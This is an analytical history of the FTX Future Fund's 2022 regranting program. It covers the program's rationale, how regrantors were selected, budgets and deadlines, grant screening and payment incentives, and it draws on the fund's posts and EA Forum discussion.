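# The FTX Future Fund Regranting Program: Origins, Rationale and Design

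## Why the Future Fund wanted many people to choose its grants (January and February 2022)

The FTX Future Fund was a philanthropic fund that gave away money in 2022 to improve humanity's long-term prospects. It was part of the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and opened to the public on 28 February 2022. That day it also announced a regranting program, which offered budgets to outside people and let them choose grants, subject to the fund's approval. More than a hundred people eventually held such budgets. The fund lasted less than nine months, ending when FTX went bankrupt in November 2022 and the fund's staff resigned. Most public knowledge of the program comes from posts by the staff, who chose how to present their reasons.

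### The fund and the people behind it

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded FTX, supplied most of the money, with "major contributions" from Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, according to the launch post, *Announcing the Future Fund* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022). At 20, Bankman-Fried had set out to "earn to give", or make as much money as possible and donate it. The idea comes from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Most of the fund's staff also came from EA. 80,000 Hours, an EA careers organization, introduced Bankman-Fried on its podcast as the biggest single source of funding committed to EA and longtermist projects. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time.

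The staff planned to give at least $100 million in 2022 and thought that in principle they could give up to $1 billion. Expectations for later years were even higher. William MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher who co-founded EA, has recalled discussing the foundation's strategy in late 2021 with Bankman-Fried and Nick Beckstead, the fund's chief executive. At the time, Bankman-Fried hoped to increase its giving to many billions of dollars.

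The fund's areas of interest included the safe development of artificial intelligence, catastrophic biological risk, better institutions, economic growth, relations between great powers, and EA itself. Beckstead told a commenter that the list was in no order of priority and that the team disagreed about the right order, although its interest in neglected existential risks such as AI and biology was "more robust" than its interest in growth. The notes to Bankman-Fried's interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast described a narrower plan for the year, with $100 million for AI and pandemic risk. The fund had no program officers, the specialists who each handle a single field at many large foundations. The staff wanted to try many fields before choosing any to specialize in.

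At launch the team had four members: Beckstead, who had come from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Leopold Aschenbrenner, MacAskill and Ketan Ramakrishnan. Only Aschenbrenner and Beckstead signed the announcement of the regranting program. Aschenbrenner was less than a year out of Columbia University, going by the dates in Fortune (2025), and later became known for a contentious year at OpenAI and running an AI hedge fund. *Announcing the Future Fund*, a notice on the economist Tyler Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution, called Aschenbrenner "a driving force" behind the fund. Avital Balwit joined later, and the staff introduced Balwit as a recent recruit in their progress report at the end of June.

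The sources differ on MacAskill's position. The launch post lists him as part of the team, and in November 2022 he, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues signed a joint resignation statement describing all five of them as "no longer employed by the Future Fund". But in *A personal statement on FTX*, MacAskill (2022) wrote of resigning from "my unpaid advisor role", and Fortune (2022) also described him as an adviser. His own description is probably accurate, since the joint statement used one phrase for five people. He said the role began on a trial basis in about January 2022.

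### What the fund added to Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy already funded a good deal of work on AI and biological risk. Under the launch post, a commenter who thought Open Philanthropy had more money than projects to spend it on asked what a second funder would add. Beckstead replied that the new fund's work was "highly continuous" with Open Philanthropy's and that the two had a "very similar" background worldview. The new fund differed in its experiments with an open call for applications, regranting and perhaps some prizes, which Beckstead hoped would launch projects that would not otherwise have happened. Beckstead also agreed with another commenter that extra grantmaking capacity would help in itself.

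That answer implies that the fund's impact would depend mostly on how it looked for projects. If a new funder thinks like an older one that has money to spare, and searches in the same way, it will mostly find projects that would have been funded anyway. In their progress report, *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022), the staff said they had assumed from the start that the best of their own staff-led grants "would largely get funded anyway". To make a difference of its own, the fund needed another way to find projects.

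### What regranting means

In regranting, a funder gives other people budgets and lets them choose the grants, subject to its approval. The Future Fund called these people regrantors. They were independent, part-time grantmakers who were not its employees and could not speak for it. The fund held the money in their discretionary budgets. Regrantors recommended grants from it, and the fund made the final decision after screening each recommendation, mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest. A second group, the grant recommenders, had no budgets, but they could propose grants through a short form, and the staff gave them some deference.

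Suppose a machine-learning researcher with a budget of $300,000 meets a student who wants to spend a summer on AI safety. The researcher decides the student is worth backing, chooses an amount, discusses it with the student and sends the fund a recommendation. The fund's staff check the recommendation for problems and arrange the payment. In an ordinary application round, the student would have to hear of the fund, wait for the round to open and persuade a stranger.

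Aschenbrenner and Beckstead (2022), in *The Future Fund's Regranting Program*, called the role "extremely independent". Regrantors had to come up with all their own ideas and were responsible for the quality of their work. However, the fund was less likely to approve grants to organizations that EA funders already routinely supported, because its staff mainly wanted to fund new things.

### The staff's case for delegating

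The announcement began from the claim that "large funders aren't always aware of the best opportunities." A funder hears about projects from applicants and from people its staff already know. It will miss capable people who belong to other social circles or have not yet thought of starting a project.

Regrantors could reach such people because they had local knowledge and different networks. Aschenbrenner and Beckstead suggested that they look for easy chances to support people they knew, or for a specific, solvable problem in their own field for which they could offer a large prize. An individual donor commented that some of their most promising grants had gone to acquaintances, and worried that conflict-of-interest rules would prevent such grants. Aschenbrenner answered that regrantors could fund people they knew if they disclosed any conflict, though the fund might still refuse. He added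 that a diverse network was part of what made a regrantor effective. Banning grants to acquaintances would have deprived the program of much of the information it was meant to collect.

The staff also hoped that other people would cover their blind spots. A funder can know all about a project and still misjudge its value. In a June update, they added that regranting brought a wider range of viewpoints into funding. That range may have been limited, because the same update describes the potential regrantors as people "who share our values". The program was therefore better placed to correct the staff's views of particular projects and people than their view of what matters most.

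Beckstead and colleagues chose decentralized methods partly because such methods could produce many grants with little work from the staff. The first 262 grants and investments averaged about $500,000. At that size, spending $1 billion in a year would have meant roughly 2,000 grants, or nearly 40 a week, for a team of four that included a part-time adviser. When people in EA asked how so few staff could handle so much money, Beckstead (2022) pointed in *Some clarifications on the Future Fund's approach to grantmaking* to both the regrantors and more than a dozen outside advisers, with particular thanks to staff at Open Philanthropy.

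The Future Fund also wanted to discover and train grantmakers. Aschenbrenner and Beckstead leaned towards people who lacked easy access to funds and who might learn from the experience, and they warned that many of the effective altruists they most admired would get no budget. This approach made sense for a fund that expected to grow, because it is hard to tell from a conversation whether someone will choose grants well, and giving them a budget produces a record that others can examine.

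The last argument was for making the experiment large. The staff's primary goal for 2022 was to run "bold and decisive tests" of funding methods that could grow very large. Poor results from a small, slow trial would not show whether the idea was bad or the trial too timid. If a bold trial failed, the staff hoped to be convinced that they should try something entirely different. In *EA and the current funding situation*, published that May, MacAskill (2022) made the related argument that the EA movement could fail by supporting harmful or poor projects, but also by showing too little ambition, which people notice much less.

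The test's size did not guarantee a decisive result. The announcement listed great grants that the fund would have missed, new projects, and new grantmakers as the benefits of success, but it included no target figures for them and no comparison group. Six months was also a short time to judge work aimed at the distant future.

### Four funding models and what failure would mean

Regranting was one of four methods the Future Fund planned to try in 2022. The methods differed in who had the idea for a project and who decided to fund it.

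| Method | Who proposes the project | Who selects it | Position on 28 February 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open applications | Applicants, guided by the fund's list of project ideas | Staff, with outside reviewers | Open until 21 March |
| Regranting | Regrantors and the people they find | Regrantors, subject to screening | First 21 regrantors invited |
| Prizes | The fund names a result it wants and others try to produce it | Not yet settled | Under consideration for later in the year |
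| Recruiting founders | The fund, which then looks for someone to lead the project | Staff | Early ideas, such as workshops, headhunting and in-house incubation |

The staff began with open applications and regranting because they could test both quickly. They thought recruiting founders might well become their main focus for the year. Beckstead and colleagues wrote that if the decentralized methods failed, they would probably move towards "more funder-led approaches", with the fund taking charge of starting projects.

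It is useful that the Future Fund wrote this down beforehand, but the inference is weaker than it looks. Regranting could disappoint because outsiders are bad at finding projects, or because there were few good projects to find. Only the first explanation favors a funder-led approach, because under the second, staff who went looking for founders would run into the same shortage. The launch post lists the number of good ideas in each field as a major uncertainty, and a poor result from regranting would have left it largely unresolved.

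### Finding projects and judging them

Some of the staff's arguments require only that regrantors find projects. Others require them to judge projects at least as well as the staff would, and these are harder to defend.

The fund would miss opportunities mostly because it didn't know about them. If it has never heard of a promising researcher, a tip is enough for the staff to investigate. The fund had a public form for recommending grants, which didn't require giving anyone a budget. The case for budgets therefore depends on motivation and time. Busy people may not search very hard if they can only send in suggestions, and staff save little time if they have to investigate every one.

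The time argument depends more on regrantors' judgment. They must be good enough judges that the staff can skip a full assessment of each grant, though they need not be better than the staff. The local-knowledge argument can depend on their judgment even more, because regrantors cannot pass on some of what they know. A supervisor who has watched a student work for two years knows things they could not convey on a form. The blind-spot argument makes sense only if regrantors are sometimes right where the staff are wrong, and the staff then let the grant through.

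The June update offers some evidence on which of these mattered in practice. The staff believed they would not otherwise have known about most of the regrants. They also estimated that they would probably have been happy to make about 80% of them, by dollar value, without deferring much to the regrantor. On those figures, regrantors were valuable mainly for finding grants, and their independent judgment changed the outcome for perhaps a fifth of the money.

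The 80% figure is weak evidence, however, because the staff were estimating their own hypothetical choices after they had seen each recommendation. The figure is also weighted by dollars, so small grants barely affect it. Of the $31 million that regrantors had moved by mid-June, 11 large grants accounted for $23 million, while 110 grants of less than $50,000 came to only about $2 million. The staff could have had doubts about all 110 and still arrived at 80%. The estimate therefore provides almost no information about small grants to individuals, where personal knowledge ought to matter most.

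Delegating judgment to more people also raises the risk that a harmful project will be recommended, because only the most optimistic of them has to favor it. Aschenbrenner and Beckstead acknowledged that the program "could cause various problems" and relied on careful selection, guidance and screening to limit them. Screening brings back some of the staff's blind spots, since they will reject a project that looks dangerous to them regardless of what the regrantor knows about it.

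### Where the idea came from

Manifund, a funding platform that later started its own regranting program, credits the Future Fund with pioneering the model, though the basic elements were older. Fast Grants, which Cowen helped to start in 2020, made very quick funding decisions for Covid-19 research. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder of longtermist work, gives individuals budgets for fast funding through its "speculation grants". Both look like plausible forerunners, but neither the launch post nor the regranting announcement mentions them, and there is no record of direct influence. The closest link is personal, as Aschenbrenner had won a grant from Emergent Ventures, another of Cowen's programs.

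The two announcements also do not identify who first suggested regranting. Cowen's praise of Aschenbrenner was for the fund as a whole. Beckstead later dated the core of the program's design to early January 2022, about eight weeks before the public launch. He wrote that much of the work from then until April went into consulting people the program might affect and changing the design to reduce the risk of harm.

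## Choosing regrantors and setting budgets and deadlines (January to April 2022)

The Future Fund settled the core of the design in early January 2022, announced a pilot on 28 February and started the full program in early April. During those three months, the staff had to decide who would get a budget, how large each budget would be, when it would expire and how much of this to make public.

### From the January design to the April launch

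In a post that May, Beckstead listed five things the staff had introduced along the way: detailed guidance for regrantors, a test period, an element of random selection, a changed pay structure and a screening system. Screening covered each grant's potential harms, conflicts of interest and effects on the EA community. The test period was a chance to find problems before the full launch. Random selection was meant to make the program fairer and to "decrease expressive stakes", which presumably means making selection or rejection seem less like a judgment of a person's standing.

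Beckstead gave no separate reason for the guidance or the new pay structure. The June update suggests a reason for the guidance, since Beckstead and colleagues credited "careful communication guidance" with helping to prevent quarrels over who had received what. Neither post describes the original pay structure or what was wrong with it.

Some of these measures were in place before the pilot began. The February announcement promised guidance, screening and pay based on the quality and volume of grants. It did not mention random selection, which Beckstead described in May, after the full program had started.

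The pilot, which served as the test period, ran for about five weeks before the staff expanded the program roughly fivefold. That was long enough to reveal confusing forms or stuck payments, but most recipients would barely have started work, so it was too early to tell whether the grants were any good. The staff were also handling the open call, which brought in more than 1,700 applications by 21 March. They aimed to decide on most of these within 14 days. They published no findings from the pilot.

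### Who could become a regrantor

The fund drew some regrantors from its existing networks and took referrals through a public form. Anyone else could apply by recommending at least one grant and then filling in a brief expression of interest. There was no fixed deadline. Aschenbrenner told a commenter that staff were reviewing forms as they arrived and hoped to invite more people by about the end of March.

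It made sense for the staff to ask for a recommendation first, as an example of the "great grant ideas that we're likely to miss" that Aschenbrenner and Beckstead were looking for. However, one recommendation is a small sample, and the staff could judge it only by their own sense of what was good. They would have thought poorly of a candidate whose best idea looked wrong to them, although some such candidates could have corrected the staff's mistakes.

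According to the announcement, the fund also wanted regrantors with expertise in its areas of interest, good judgment about people and projects, diverse networks, entrepreneurial drive and a willingness to experiment. The staff valued drive because they thought the best grants would "require actively going out and helping things get started". Regrantors also had to treat applicants well and consider how their grants would affect the fields they funded.

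An application form can show expertise fairly well, but judgment and drive are easier to assess in people one already knows. That would have helped the fund's existing contacts, though the staff's preference for people without easy access to money worked against them. The fund never said how many regrantors came by each route. By June it had closed several forms, including its public form for recommending grants, because they had provided less useful information than the staff had hoped.

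MathiasKB (2022), a supporter of the program, felt "slightly queasy" that the fund's way of choosing grantmakers might perpetuate the biases of the existing ones. MathiasKB's post, *Issues with centralised grantmaking*, published on 4 April on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, compares grantmakers to antivirus programs. Two programs that catch the same 90% of viruses are no better than one, but if their failures are unrelated, the second catches 90% of what the first missed, and together they catch 99%.

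Regrantors chosen by the staff would probably fall somewhere in between. If the staff alone would find 90% of good projects, and the regrantors found only a third of the rest, the total would rise to about 93%. The value of another grantmaker therefore depends on both their skill and how different they are from the existing ones. A commenter under *Issues with centralised grantmaking* suggested recruiting grantmakers from different countries and academic backgrounds instead of just recruiting more. That would diversify their blind spots without increasing the number of people who could fund something harmful. The Future Fund published nothing about its regrantors' backgrounds, so outsiders cannot tell how varied the group was.

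### Random selection and the comparison group

Giving budgets to a hundred people in a small movement was likely to cause resentment, because friends, colleagues and funders in EA are often the same people. The Future Fund tried to limit this partly by warning in its announcement that the regrantors would not be a "who's who" of EA.

Random selection could do more to soften rejection. Suppose the staff have 100 budgets and 200 suitable candidates. If they rank the candidates and take the top 100, everyone left out learns that the staff placed them in the bottom half, whereas people who lose a lottery learn nothing about where they stood among the 200. A lottery is also fairer in that equally good candidates have an equal chance. It keeps staff from favoring friends in the final choice, though they can still do so when they decide who is suitable.

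A lottery spares people's feelings only if they know about it, and the fund may have told candidates privately. In June the staff reported less "interpersonal drama" than they had expected, and gave partly random participation as one reason. They may not have heard every complaint, since people who hoped for money from the fund had a reason to keep quiet.

The staff wrote that they had "in part randomized participation in the different programs", meaning that it was partly chance whether someone became a regrantor or a grant recommender without a budget. They did not say what the odds were, how many people they assigned this way, or whether chance affected the size of anyone's budget.

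Random assignment also created a comparison group. The case for budgets rested partly on the idea that people search harder when they have money to give, and the fund could have tested this by comparing the projects that similar people found with and without a budget. Parker Whitfill, commenting on the June update, noted that economists use the random assignment of judges in a similar way, and suggested using the fund's randomness to learn what kinds of grantmaker make better grants. The staff did not reply to the suggestion, which would have required them to assess projects a few years later, including those they had turned down.

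Even a careful comparison would have been hard to interpret. Regrantors had budgets and the staff deferred to them more, so either could explain a difference in results. A recommender could also pass a good idea to a friend with a budget. The staff would also have had to exclude from the comparison everyone whose role they had chosen deliberately.

The fund never published such a comparison. The only figures for a recommender come from a comment under Deogin's *Some important questions for the EA Leadership* (2022), a post written days after FTX collapsed. The fund approved 11 of the commenter's 21 recommendations, or 32% by value, so the rejected ones were on average more than twice as large. The commenter understood that people with budgets faced a lower bar. If so, the lottery was unfair in one way, because two equally good candidates could propose the same grant and get different answers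 depending on which role they had drawn.

### How large the budgets were

The figures in the February announcement differ slightly from those in the June update, which is also inconsistent with itself in two places.

| Feature | Announcement, 28 February | Update, end of June |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot group | 21 regrantors invited | 20 people |
| Full group | More regrantors to follow in "a month or so" | More than 100 regrantors |
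| Grant recommenders | Not mentioned | More than 50 in the summary, more than 60 in the detailed account |
| Budgets | Typically $250,000 to a few million dollars | $100,000 to a few million dollars, with more of them near the bottom |
| Total pool | Not stated | More than $100 million |
| End of the trial | After about six months | End of September in one passage, October in others |

Most of the differences are minor. One of the 21 people invited to the pilot may have declined, and "more than 50" is consistent with a number above 60. Six months from early April is early October, so the two end dates may be only days apart.

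The staff did not explain why they lowered the minimum budget. Smaller budgets would have let them include more people and lose less on a bad choice, and also suited beginners. In February, an individual donor had commented that they were not confident they were ready to direct $250,000 or more a year, though Aschenbrenner encouraged them to apply anyway.

Dividing $100 million among 100 regrantors gives an average of $1 million each. Both figures are lower bounds, so the true average could be higher or lower. The typical budget was smaller than the average because a few large budgets raised the average.

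The first budgets may also have been smaller than this division suggests, because the staff described the pool as money for regrantors and grant recommenders together and did not say whether it included later top-ups. Still, the pool was a large commitment to an untested method, at least equal to the minimum that the fund had planned to give away by all methods in 2022.

The June update's examples of support for individuals included two AI safety research grants, of $42,600 and $37,500. A budget of $100,000 would cover both, but not the update's $175,000 grant to a recent law graduate for work on biosecurity. The largest regrant on the staff's list was $5 million to Ought for Elicit, an AI research assistant. That is at or above the top of the stated range for a whole budget, and the staff did not say whether several regrantors had combined their money or the fund had made an exception.

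### The six-month deadline

A regrantor with $1 million and six months had to find good uses for about $38,000 a week while working part-time. Any money left at the end went back to the fund.

The deadline gave busy people a reason to start looking immediately. It also meant that the staff could expect some results within the year and could take budgets back from inactive regrantors without dismissing anyone.

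The main risk was careless spending near the deadline. A regrantor whose budget is about to lapse can come to prefer a mediocre grant to none, even though the fund could still use the money elsewhere. Regrantors' pay depended partly on volume, which strengthened this incentive. A short window also favors people the regrantor already knows and projects that are ready to start. New organizations, which were among the things the fund most wanted, may need months of conversation before they have a founder and a plan.

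The staff could also renew budgets, and by mid-June some of the most active regrantors had spent all of theirs and received more. The possibility of renewal gave regrantors a reason to spend early and well, because the staff would look at their first grants before adding money. It also let the fund start people on small budgets and give more to those who used them well. But the first renewals came within about four months of the pilot's launch, when few projects could have had results, so the staff must have relied mainly on how promising the grants looked.

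More than half of the regrantors had made no grants by mid-June, even though many people in EA feared that the money was going out too fast. Beckstead's May post was partly a reply to that fear. Manifund also had trouble with slow grantmaking when it later gave regrantors budgets for a six-month round. One of its founders wrote that grants were going out more slowly than expected and called unspent budgets one of the team's top concerns.

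### Why the list of regrantors stayed private

On 1 March a commenter asked whether the fund would name its first regrantors. Aschenbrenner replied that it was not planning to publish the list "for now" and gave no reason. The recorded arguments for keeping the list secret come from other people, mostly in a discussion under the June update.

On 3 July, a commenter called Quinn asked why people could not look up, for example, the email address of every regrantor interested in a given problem. Jeff Kaufman guessed that regrantors would be overwhelmed by people seeking grants. He also thought that a directory would miss the point of the program, which was to use what regrantors already knew. Ryan Carey made a more serious objection, that a public list would make the system "very gameable". Someone with a harmful project could go from one regrantor to the next until one agreed to fund it.

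A commenter called Gavin added that an applicant could read a regrantor's whole blog and design a project to appeal to them. Gavin also worried about flattery, because a person known to have money to give away can no longer tell why others are being friendly. A former grantmaker had told Gavin that this was part of why they quit, and Gavin would probably have refused to be a public regrantor. Another commenter, Linch, shared the fear but doubted that money was clearly worse in this respect than the jobs, advice and prestige that people in EA already wanted from one another.

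These are good reasons not to publish email addresses, but weaker reasons to withhold names after the grants had gone out, when applicants could no longer influence the decisions. Screening also gave the fund some protection against harmful projects, whoever recommended them.

Gavin listed nepotism and weak accountability among the drawbacks of secrecy but thought a public list would have greater ones. Without the regrantors' names, no one outside the fund could judge their records or check whether they favored acquaintances. Some of the grants were also private. Deogin reported that the fund had paid for a project of theirs but refused to list it on its website. In May Peter Wildeford had pointed out that undisclosed grants made the fund hard to criticize, and Bankman-Fried had agreed.

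People without connections also had fewer ways to seek funding. Gavin noted that the open call had balanced the private list by giving strangers somewhere to apply. But the call had closed in March, the staff had no plans for another in the next few months, and the public form for recommending grants was gone. Gavin suggested that regrantors could post anonymous descriptions of what they were looking for, with an application form attached. There is no sign that the fund adopted this idea. In October another commenter asked whether people seeking money could approach regrantors, guessed not, and got no reply.

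The Future Fund kept its list of regrantors private, so outsiders could not question individual choices. Manifund later published its regrantors' names and their reasons for each grant, so that the public could give feedback and regrantors could build track records. An anonymous commenter on its announcement objected that a founder's partner had received a $50,000 budget despite having little experience. The founder confirmed the relationship, said the two of them had budgets mainly to test their own website, and invited readers to judge the grants made so far.

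## How recommendations were checked and regrantors paid (April to June 2022)

With the list of regrantors private, the Future Fund's small staff checked the grants themselves and typically approved a recommendation within 72 hours. They could work that fast partly because they mainly looked for reasons to refuse a grant and left the regrantor to judge whether the project was good.

### From idea to payment

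A regrantor first had to find a project and settle the details with the people who would carry it out. Aschenbrenner and Beckstead expected regrantors to do "all the necessary communication with grantees". The fund would pay the grantee after approving the recommendation, and planned to provide little else beyond basic written guidance.

In his May post, Beckstead described the usual steps between recommendation and payment for all grants. A staff member screened the proposal for red flags. If it needed a closer look, colleagues discussed it in Slack channels the fund had created for particular risks, such as legal trouble, bad publicity, harm to the EA community and interference with other EA grantmakers. Technical experts reviewed it if their knowledge was relevant. Another staff member then had to endorse the grant, and someone reviewed it independently before the final sign-off.

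Interference with other grantmakers is the least obvious of these risks. Suppose another funder has rejected a project because of a confidential complaint about its founder. A regrantor unaware of the complaint could then fund the project. The fund's staff were more likely to hear about such a complaint because they often consulted Open Philanthropy.

Beckstead wrote that the process for regrants focused on avoiding harm and that suggestions for improving a grant were optional. He did not say whether regrants skipped any steps. If each one needed a screener, a second endorsement and a separate sign-off, the staff had a heavy workload, because they approved 168 regrants between the start of the pilot and mid-June, or about 11 a week, while also handling the open call.

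The fund assessed the merits of open call applications more closely than those of regrants. Two people reviewed each application, and at least two more experts reviewed most of those the fund accepted. Beckstead described no comparable review of regrants.

### The presumption of approval

The staff's policy was to "presumptively approve" regrants after screening them, as Beckstead and colleagues put it in June. A regrantor did not have to show that a grant was among the best uses of the money. If the staff thought a project was harmless but had only a one-in-three chance of achieving anything useful, they might well have rejected it in the open call but would probably have approved it as a regrant.

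The February announcement listed harm, conflicts of interest, and inconsistency with the fund's charitable mission and tax-exempt status as the main grounds for refusal. In June the staff listed community effects in place of the last. They presumably still applied the charitable test, since a charity that spends money on other purposes can lose its tax exemption. The higher bar for organizations that EA funders already supported was unrelated to harm. Those organizations could approach funders themselves, so a regrantor's local knowledge added less.

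Regrantors could fund people they knew if they disclosed any conflict of interest, as Aschenbrenner had told a donor. The donor proposed labeling such grants clearly and staking more of the regrantor's reputation on them. That would have been hard to do publicly while regrantors were anonymous.

The fund published no definition of a conflict of interest. In a movement as close-knit as EA, it matters a great deal whether an old friendship counts as one. Staff could catch an undeclared conflict only if they happened to know about the relationship. They were least likely to know when the grantee came from outside their own circles, and those were the grantees the program most wanted to reach.

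It is unclear how much freedom the presumption gave regrantors in practice. Commenting on Deogin's post that November, Charlie Guthmann described being approached by a regrantor who seemed stressed about getting grants accepted and was mostly guessing what the staff would allow. If regrantors generally behaved that way, Guthmann argued, the program did more to attract applicants than to change who held power. But Guthmann had spoken to only one person, who may have been a grant recommender without a budget. People used the two terms loosely. For example, Greg Colbourn, the recommender who had 11 of 21 proposals approved, called himself a regrantor.

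Colbourn argued in the same discussion that because the fund could veto grants, regrantors had influence over the money but not control of it. That is formally correct, but how much the veto mattered in practice depends on how often the staff refused regrantors' grants, which they did not publish. Colbourn suggested that a real transfer of control would mean giving regrantors the money outright, but was torn about this because one person's bad judgment could then do harm that nobody else could stop.

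### Braden Leach and Manifold Markets

The staff's main example of a quick decision being useful was a grant to Braden Leach, a law student at Berkeley. A regrantor came across Leach's paper on the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, and offered to fund Leach to work on biosecurity full time. Leach also had an offer from a law firm and had to decide soon. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, and Leach accepted it. It provided $175,000 for research and writing at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

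A day was enough because a lawyer writing about biosecurity policy poses few obvious dangers, and under the presumption the staff did not need to decide whether funding Leach was the best available use of $175,000. The regrantor had already made that judgment, partly from a paper that the staff may not have read. Beckstead and colleagues credited the regrantor with making the difference between the two careers. That is plausible, though they chose the case to illustrate the value of speed and included no account from Leach.

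One regrantor, Linchuan Zhang, added a check of his own when considering Manifold Markets, a startup that runs a prediction market, where people bet play money on future events and the odds serve as forecasts. Zhang had reviewed the company's earlier application to the Long-Term Future Fund, a separate EA fund. In March 2022, while the regranting program was still in its pilot, he revealed that he was a regrantor and offered to lead Manifold's first investment round. He proposed $250,000 at a valuation cap of $10 million, and a further $750,000 if the company raised the same amount elsewhere.

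Under this kind of agreement, the investor pays now and receives shares later, usually when the company next sells shares at a fixed price. The cap is the highest company value the parties will use to calculate the investor's stake. With a $10 million cap, the first $250,000 would buy about 2.5% of the company, or more if the later valuation was below the cap.

To receive the second part of the offer, $750,000, Manifold had to persuade investors to risk their own money, so somebody other than Zhang had to examine the company's prospects. The fund's screening did not require such an examination. Investors' interest is still imperfect evidence for a philanthropist, because they may care only about whether a company will make money. The June update listed the full $1 million, which suggests that Manifold met the condition. Austin Chen, one of Manifold's founders, later considered the arrangement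 wise because it had forced the company to learn how to pitch to investors.

Manifold also applied to the open call that month, asking for money to let its users bet on behalf of charities. It received $500,000, but the decision took eight weeks, which Chen came to see as reasonable. Regranting cannot explain all of the difference in speed, since betting with charitable money raises legal questions that an ordinary investment does not.

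Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, also stood to gain from the investment. It was to receive the shares, and Bankman-Fried signed the agreement himself. The published conflict rules covered what a regrantor might gain from a grant but did not mention gains to the funder's own business. There is no sign that Alameda's interest influenced Zhang's recommendation. Neither of the fund's two main posts on regranting explains how the charitable test applied to investments.

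### Control after payment

Elizabeth Van Nostrand, a freelance researcher, received two grants totaling $33,000 through a regrantor in the summer of 2022. The grants funded a project to find or train research analysts who could do work like hers, or assistants to help them. When the project ended, about a fifth of the money was left, and the regrantor gave her permission to spend it on anything reasonable.

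This was a sensible way to handle roughly $6,000, since reviewing a new plan might have taken staff time worth more than the money it saved. But the staff had screened a particular project, and permission to spend the remainder on something else removed much of the point of that screening. Van Nostrand recalled "some but not much oversight" of regrantors. She also said she was told she owed no tax on the grants, and she came to see this advice as the clearest warning sign she had received about the foundation. She was only one grantee, and others may have been supervised more closely. The fund published no reporting requirements for regrants.

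### The oversight dispute of May 2022

By the time the full program began, many people in EA were uneasy about how freely the movement was spending money. Rosenfeld (2022) described this unease on 12 April in *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics*, which discussed flights, student retreats and free dinners but not regrants. Rosenfeld thought most of the spending was probably justified but worried that it looked self-serving and gave people a financial reason to agree with their funders. A single careless funder could also attract bad headlines. Regranting carried a similar risk, although one team screened every proposal.

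In May, Beckstead replied to people who seemed to think that the fund's procedure was "YOLO #sendit", meaning that it approved whatever came in. He called many of their concerns reasonable, because grants determine how people spend much of their working lives and mistakes can affect a whole community. He then set out the review steps to correct that impression. He said the fund had paid for little of the community-building work that critics had in mind and was not the main funder of that work. He took no position on whether the spending was excessive, but said the staff had begun to treat such grants as more sensitive. He also accepted some blame for the confusion, because the fund's launch publicity had stressed ambition and quick decisions, and the staff had since said too little about how they worked.

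One commenter found the new details "extremely reassuring". Another doubted that anyone could carry out a complex review within the two weeks advertised in the open call. Earlier that month, MacAskill had offered reassurance by pointing out that the fund had rejected more than 95% of open-call applications, a figure that did not cover regrants. A commenter under Beckstead's post replied that a rejection rate depends heavily on who applies, and that a Walmart in Washington, DC had reportedly turned away 97.4% of its job applicants.

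A more serious criticism came from a commenter who admired the fund's speed and did not want it to spend less. The commenter argued that Fast Grants, the Covid-19 research fund, could be informal because it was much smaller than the US National Institutes of Health, which spends more than $40 billion a year. The FTX Foundation was on its way to becoming the largest funder in EA, so its habits would become the norm for EA funding. The commenter wanted it to be as ambitious about its process as about its results.

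The comparison is a good one, although Open Philanthropy could still fund good projects that the Future Fund rejected, whereas another funder could not undo a harmful grant. Beckstead's post answered the charge that there was no procedure, but it gave no figures for how often a review had stopped or changed a grant, so it did not show how well the procedure worked.

### The errors that screening could miss

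Screening was best suited to catching harms that someone could recognize in advance, such as a legal problem, a likely scandal or a declared conflict of interest. It was a poor way to find weak projects, because a research project that will produce nothing of value shows none of these problems, and its paperwork can look much like that of a project that will succeed.

The fund had few other ways to find such projects. When a commenter asked whether it made a rough cost-benefit estimate for each grant, the fund replied that staff tended to do so when they disagreed about a large grant or a field of work, which was a minority of decisions. Estimates were probably even rarer for regrants, because staff had less reason to argue about their merit. In the same reply, the fund said that when it asked the public to report mistakes, it mainly wanted to hear about problems that people could notice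 "without doing a fancy calculation". Public feedback was therefore likely to catch the same kind of error as screening.

In June, Beckstead and colleagues reported that the program had avoided harmful grants better than they had expected. Screening had stopped some recommendations that looked harmful or inappropriate, but not many. They acknowledged that it might also have blocked worthwhile grants when they were unsure of the risks. Staff may have found few harmful proposals because the regrantors were careful, or because staff did not recognize some of the dangers. Finding out which would have required a much more thorough investigation of a sample of approved grants.

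A weak project also wastes more than money. If Leach's research had come to nothing, Leach would have given up a law-firm job for it, and the grant would still have counted as a success under a check for harm.

The screening also covered only the people receiving money. Peter Wildeford asked in a comment on Beckstead's post whether putting FTX's name on the fund had been a mistake, since a scandal at the exchange could then damage EA, but nobody from the fund answered.

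### Pay for regrantors

The fund checked the merit of recommendations only lightly beforehand and relied more on rewarding regrantors afterwards. It could renew the budgets of those who had done well, and it paid regrantors according to the volume and quality of their grants. Part of their pay depended on whether the fund itself later supported projects they had seeded.

The fund published no rates. It also did not say whether volume meant dollars or the number of grants, who would judge quality, or how long a regrantor could wait for a project to win further support.

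Paying for volume compensates people for work they might otherwise put off, and costs nothing when a regrantor makes no grants. But a mediocre grant counts as long as it passes screening. If volume is measured in dollars, this method also favors large grants over small ones that take nearly as much effort. Ozzie Gooen, who had worked on the Long-Term Future Fund, later suggested that some regrantors might ask for about 5%. At that rate, which was not the Future Fund's, a $1 million grant would earn its regrantor $50,000, while a $3,000 grant for a student's summer research would earn $150.

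Paying for quality should discourage careless grants, but, as with budget renewals, the staff would have had to judge most projects by their promise.

The payment for later support gave regrantors a reason to look for small projects that could grow, which the fund especially wanted, and to care about what happened after the first grant. It also tied part of their reward to the staff's decision to commit more of the fund's money.

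The staff still made that decision, so a regrantor who saw value where they did not would earn nothing extra for being right, even though the program was supposed to cover the staff's blind spots. The payment also did little to reward useful grants that needed no follow-up, such as the $150,000 that helped Moncef Slaoui write a memoir about running Operation Warp Speed, the US program to develop Covid-19 vaccines. And it created its own conflict of interest, because a regrantor who praised a former grantee to the staff might be paid if the staff agreed.

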